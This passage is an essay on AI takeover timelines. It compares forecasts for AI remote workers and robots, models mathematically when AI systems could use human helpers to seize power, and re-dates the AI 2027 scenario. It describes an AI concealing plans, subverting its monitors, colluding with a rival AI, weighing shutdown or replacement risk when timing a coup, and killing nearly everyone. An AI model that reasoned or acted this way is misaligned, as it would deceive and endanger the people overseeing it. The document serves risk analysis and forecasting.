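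How long people keep this leverage depends on whether Cotra or Lee is right about robots. If Cotra's account in 80,000 Hours is right, people might have a year or two after AI surpasses the experts, which is very little time to discover what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out. If Lee is right, they would have decades, and an AI would have to keep millions of people cooperating throughout, with many chances for them to rebel and for rival AI systems to help them.

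The end of the period may be hard to recognise. Cotra expects a stage when robots are everywhere, a few people are still doing odd jobs throughout the AI industry, and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. If those people threatened to stop work, neither they nor the AI systems would know whether a strike would do much damage.

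## How far the dates move: a comparison, a calculation and AI 2027 re-dated

AI systems would need human helpers only until they had enough robots, so using people could bring a takeover forward by at most the time the systems would otherwise spend waiting for those robots. Forecasters who give dates for both AI remote workers and robots put that wait at anywhere from almost nothing to about forty years.

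The newest forecast for automating remote work comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo runs. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The other forecasts in this table come from earlier sections.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date or probability | Definition |
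|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | Legg | 65% before 2028 | Can do the kinds of thinking people typically can |
| Remote work | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 | Can automate all white-collar work |
| Remote work | Cotra | Early 2030s | Better than any expert at remote work |
| Remote work | Alexander | 50% by 2034 | Can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs |
| Remote work | Redwood Research | Second half of 2034 | Beats top experts at all remote work |
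| Remote work | Lee | Would not be surprised by 2036 | Has the mental abilities to sustain itself |
| Robots | Denain and Rivière | 5–10 million a year by end of 2030 is plausible | Humanoids, if demand surges at the end of 2027 |
| Robots | Metaculus | August 2032 | Robots can build a small house on their own |
| Robots | Brooks | After September 2035 | First profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity |
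| Physical production | Cotra | Mid-2032 | AI production would suffer more from losing AIs than people |
| Physical production | Redwood Research | Late 2034 | Same test, covering production and war |
| Physical production | Lee | About 2076 | AI could sustain itself without people |
| Superhuman science | Alexander | About 2038 | Smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields |

Lee's dates are the furthest apart, at about forty years. Cotra expects a wait of only a year or two after AI surpasses experts at remote work. Redwood Research's medians for remote work and physical production are within months of each other, so on those dates having people do the physical work would save an AI system almost no time. The gap grows to nearly four years if an AI could start using people as soon as it contributed more to AI research than they did.

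### Why one person's date minus another's is misleading

Combining dates from different forecasts can produce gaps that nobody has forecast. Brooks's date is more than seven years after Legg's, which would leave AI systems without useful humanoids for that long. The Metaculus date for house-building is two years before Alexander's, so house-building robots would arrive before AI remote workers.

One problem is that the forecasters have different events in mind. Mowshowitz lists six things that people's "timelines" may count down to: an AI with particular capabilities, some effect on the physical world, the point after which people can no longer change the outcome, AI running AI research without people, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. These could be years apart even in one person's forecast.

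The forecasts also rest on different assumptions about how people will behave. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Earlier forecasts from the same group, the AI Futures Project, were less clear about this. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Since August, all the group's forecasts have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Denain and Rivière assume a sudden surge in demand for robots, with ordinary people managing the factories.

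A bigger problem is that the two dates depend on each other, because AI remote workers could help develop the robots. An early date from an optimist about AI and a late one from a sceptic about robots may therefore be based on incompatible assumptions.

### A worked example

Probabilities avoid some of this trouble if they all come from one consistent view. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance of competent AI remote workers by 2030 and a 10% chance of enough robots for a takeover by then. Suppose also that enough robots arrive by 2030 only if the remote workers do. Then there is a 10% chance that a takeover without human helpers is possible by 2030.

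Helpers matter in the other 60% of cases, where the remote workers exist but the robots don't. Call *q* the chance that, in such a case, AI systems could find enough people and direct them well enough. If *w* is the chance of remote workers and *r* the chance of robots, the chance that a takeover is possible is

*P* = *r* + (*w* − *r*) × *q*

With *q* at 30%, this gives 10% + 60% × 30% = 28%, nearly three times the figure without helpers. With *q* at 2%, it gives 11.2%, so helpers make hardly any difference.

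The table shows the result for three robot forecasts, keeping the chance of remote workers at 70%, so readers can see whether forecasting robots still matters.

| Chance of enough robots by 2030 | *q* = 2% | *q* = 30% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3% | 24.5% | 63.5% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 28% | 64% |
| 20% | 21% | 35% | 65% |

If *q* is 2%, the answer depends almost entirely on the robot forecast, but if *q* is 90%, quadrupling the chance of robots adds only 1.5 percentage points. At 30%, a one-point change in either number has a similar effect, but *q* is much harder to estimate. Factory construction and the supply of parts limit how many robots could exist by 2030, whereas no experiment so far could show whether *q* is closer to 2% or 90%. Most of the uncertainty in the answer therefore comes from *q*.

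A large change in the probability for 2030 doesn't necessarily move the median date much. Suppose the chance of enough robots rises by eight percentage points a year after 2030, reaching 50% in 2035, and the chance of remote workers rises by five points a year. With *q* fixed at 30%, the chance that a takeover is possible reaches 50% in early 2033, about two years sooner than with robots alone. With *q* at 2%, it reaches 50% less than two months sooner. If *q* is above two-thirds, the median is before 2030.

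### How the number of people affects *q*

The more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that one of them will ruin it. As a simple model, suppose each person who knows the purpose of the work has a 1% chance of exposing it in time for others to stop it, independently of everyone else. If that is the only thing that can go wrong, then with *n* such people,

*q* = 0.99^*n*

| People who know | *q* | Chance a takeover is possible by 2030 |
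|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 64% |
| 50 | 61% | 46% |
| 120 | 30% | 28% |
| 390 | 2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 10% |

The 1% is a guess, and the numbers of people depend on it. If each person had a 0.1% chance of exposing the plan, an AI system could involve about 1,200 people before *q* fell to 30%.

The number of people involved also has to include those who leave, because they take what they know with them. A project that lost one person in six every two months, as Active Site's trial did, and replaced them would need about 240 people over a year to keep 120 positions filled. In the model, that would cut *q* from 30% to 9%, and the chance that a takeover is possible from 28% to about 15%.

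This model probably underestimates the AI's chances on large projects. A thousand builders who think they are working on an ordinary factory have nothing to expose, so a project with a thousand builders and ten informed managers might have a *q* closer to that for ten people. But the model also leaves out the difficulty of finding enough skilled people and getting them to work well together, which increases as a project grows.

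An AI system with official approval might not need to hide its workers or factories. Governments could know about all of them and still be wrong about whom the factories would eventually serve. The number of people would then hardly affect the risk of exposure, and *q* could be high even for a project that employed millions. AI 2027 describes this kind of takeover.

### What happens in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. It has two endings, and AI takes over in the one where the company decides not to slow down.

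In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain releases a cheap AI remote worker in July 2027 that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. An AI that outperforms every human AI researcher follows in August, and a superintelligence in December. December is also probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future, although the AI has no robot army. It has become a trusted adviser to officials and company leaders, and it quietly uses that position to gain more freedom. Kokotajlo and his coauthors say the story would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

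During 2028, the US and China set up special economic zones where AI systems plan the factories and direct people through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month. In 2029, the American and Chinese AI systems arrange to replace themselves with a joint successor that people believe will serve both countries. In mid-2030, the successor kills nearly everyone.

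The gap between the remote worker and mass production of robots is about 17 months. People are already building the factories, so AI systems don't spend those months waiting for robots.

### How the authors have changed their dates

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note explaining that, by publication, 2027 was their single most likely year but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the scenario's first big milestone, an AI that can do the best human programmer's job, was 2030.

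Their dates then moved later. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence had reached 2029 by his September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. One reason was a METR study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but thought they were working faster. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had.

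After moving later, the forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the pace at 70–90%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that in an interview recorded in July, his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

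METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts again. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the scenario. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027.

The forecasters used several methods, which gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods are not independent, because several use METR's estimate. That estimate is also uncertain, as METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up at Anthropic were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model, and the forecasters haven't worked out why it was wrong.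 Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. The end of 2028 is therefore still a reasonable later date to compare with the original.

### Which dates would move

The next table re-dates AI 2027 by moving the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher to the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median forecast as of July 2026. The scenario's intervals stay the same, so every date moves 16 months later. Using the November forecast instead would keep the dates within several months of the originals.

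| Event | AI 2027 | Re-dated | Would using people instead of robots bring it forward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | December 2028 | No, the work is on computers |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2029 | No, for the same reason |
| People lose their last plausible chance of control | December 2027 | April 2029 | No, the AI relies on advice and politics |
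| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | April 2030 | No, people already build the factories |
| AI kills nearly everyone | Mid-2030 | Late 2031 | No, AI systems must first be able to survive alone |

None of AI 2027's main dates moves, because the scenario already assumes that people do the early physical work. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra cites it as an example of AI systems using people to become self-sufficient. The extinction date also depends on self-sufficiency. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that AI systems could move against people around 2030 because by then they would have automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

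No open seizure of power happens in AI 2027, but the date when one becomes possible would move if people did the physical work. By late 2029 there are so many robots that everyone knows AI systems could overpower people. A forecaster who thought a takeover needed that kind of force would say it became possible in 2029. But in December 2027, with hardly any robots, the superintelligence "could plausibly launch an overt coup right now", though people might manage to switch it off. That coup would have to rely on people for nearly all its physical work. A forecaster who counted it would say a takeover became possible about two years sooner.

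Karnofsky's argument might move the date five months earlier still, to the release of the cheap remote worker in July 2027, but the AI systems would be much less capable when they started. The extra shift is small because AI research moves so quickly in the scenario. If research were slower, the time between an ordinary remote worker and a superintelligence could be much longer.

### If people refused to build the robots

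AI 2027 already has people doing physical work, so removing them changes the scenario more than adding them does. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo said AI systems would at first pay millions of people to work in the special economic zones, and would coach unskilled workers so closely that each became "kind of like a 'moist robot'". Without those people, the robot factories would take much longer to build, which would delay the date when AI systems could survive alone.

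Kokotajlo based the speed of the build-up on how quickly countries converted their economies during the Second World War, then assumed that superintelligent managers could be about five times as fast. He justifies the factor of five by arguing that the best human managers are far better than very good ones. If Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, people have evidently not reached the limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk.

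This is a reason to expect some speed-up, but it is weak evidence for a fivefold one. SpaceX may have beaten its rivals partly because they were unusually slow, and a better manager can't make every machine run faster. Denain and Rivière allow three years, from the end of 2027, for production to reach 5–10 million humanoids a year. At five times that speed, it would take about seven months, less than Tesla needed to get from breaking ground in Shanghai to its first trial cars. At twice the speed, it would take 18 months and finish in mid-2029.

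AI 2027's figure of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, is above that range, though it includes all kinds of robots, and some are easier to make than humanoids. That part of the story seems quite likely to happen a year or so later than AI 2027 has it. The delay would lengthen the period in which AI systems needed people, but it wouldn't change when they first had enough influence to stay in charge.

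Kokotajlo replies that shortages and regulations also slowed wartime production, so the historical figures already reflect such delays. Critics have suggested that particular minerals could be a limit, but Kokotajlo found that none came close to changing his conclusion. Precision gearboxes are a more serious candidate, but manufacturers could make more of them, so a shortage seems more likely to delay production than to limit it permanently.

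### When slow or reluctant workers cancel the gain

People may also do the work more slowly than robots would. Suppose AI remote workers arrive in 2030, capable robots arrive in 2033, and robots could finish a project in a year, by 2034. An AI that hires people in 2030 would finish two years sooner, in 2032, if they need two years for the project, but no sooner if they need four. In general, hiring people stops being faster once the extra time they take is as long as the wait for robots.

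Cotra expects robots to follow soon after remote workers, so fairly modest problems with hiring, training or strikes could cancel out all the time saved by using people. The same problems would barely matter on Lee's dates, because people would still finish decades before robots even if the work took them ten years longer.

Exposure is harder to weigh, because it matters only if somebody acts on it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that the AI is working against the company, and a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using the AI, mainly because a Chinese rival is two months behind. The scenario is fictional, but the incentives are realistic. In the model above, *q* falls with every extra person who might talk, but it would fall much more slowly if the authorities were likely to ignore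 a warning.

Trying the faster route could also delay takeover by every route if the attempt were discovered. The AI Futures Project has since published AI 2040: Plan A, in which the US and China agree to hold AI back and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its authors put the chance of something like this at 5–20%. Catching an AI system recruiting people for a takeover would presumably make such an agreement more likely.

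### AI systems might prefer to wait

Even if people could do the work, an AI system might choose to wait for robots. The superintelligence in AI 2027 does this when it passes up its chance of a coup in December 2027. Its successor waits even longer, because it cares a great deal about succeeding and its chances improve as it gathers more power. Most people see the long peace as proof that the AI is safe.

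How long an AI should wait depends on what it might lose in the meantime. Suppose it has a 40% chance of success if it acts now with human helpers, and a 95% chance if it acts in two years with robots. If *d* is the chance each year that people discover its plans, shut it down or replace it, waiting is better when

95% × (1 − *d*)² > 40%

which is true for any *d* below about 35%. These numbers are invented, but they show that an AI which cared only about eventual success would accept quite a large risk of discovery in return for much better odds.

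By 2028 the AI systems in the scenario face a much smaller risk than that, because they have completely subverted the system that monitors them. A real AI's position might be less secure. Companies replace their models every few months, and a model that expected its successor to have different goals would lose its chance if it waited two years. The rival company's AI might also get robots first. The two AI systems make a deal in the scenario, but real ones might fail to, and each would then have a reason to act before the other was ready.

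Waiting would delay the takeover attempt without changing the date when a takeover becomes possible. On this account, an AI system could spend the years before its robots are ready making itself useful and gaining people's trust. Those years would be safe for people only if they could still take back control. In AI 2027 they can't, because officials already depend on the AI's advice and would hear about any danger mainly from the AI itself. Impatient AI systems, such as a model that a company is about to replace, are the most likely to try early with human helpers, and their attempts would also be the most likely to fail.
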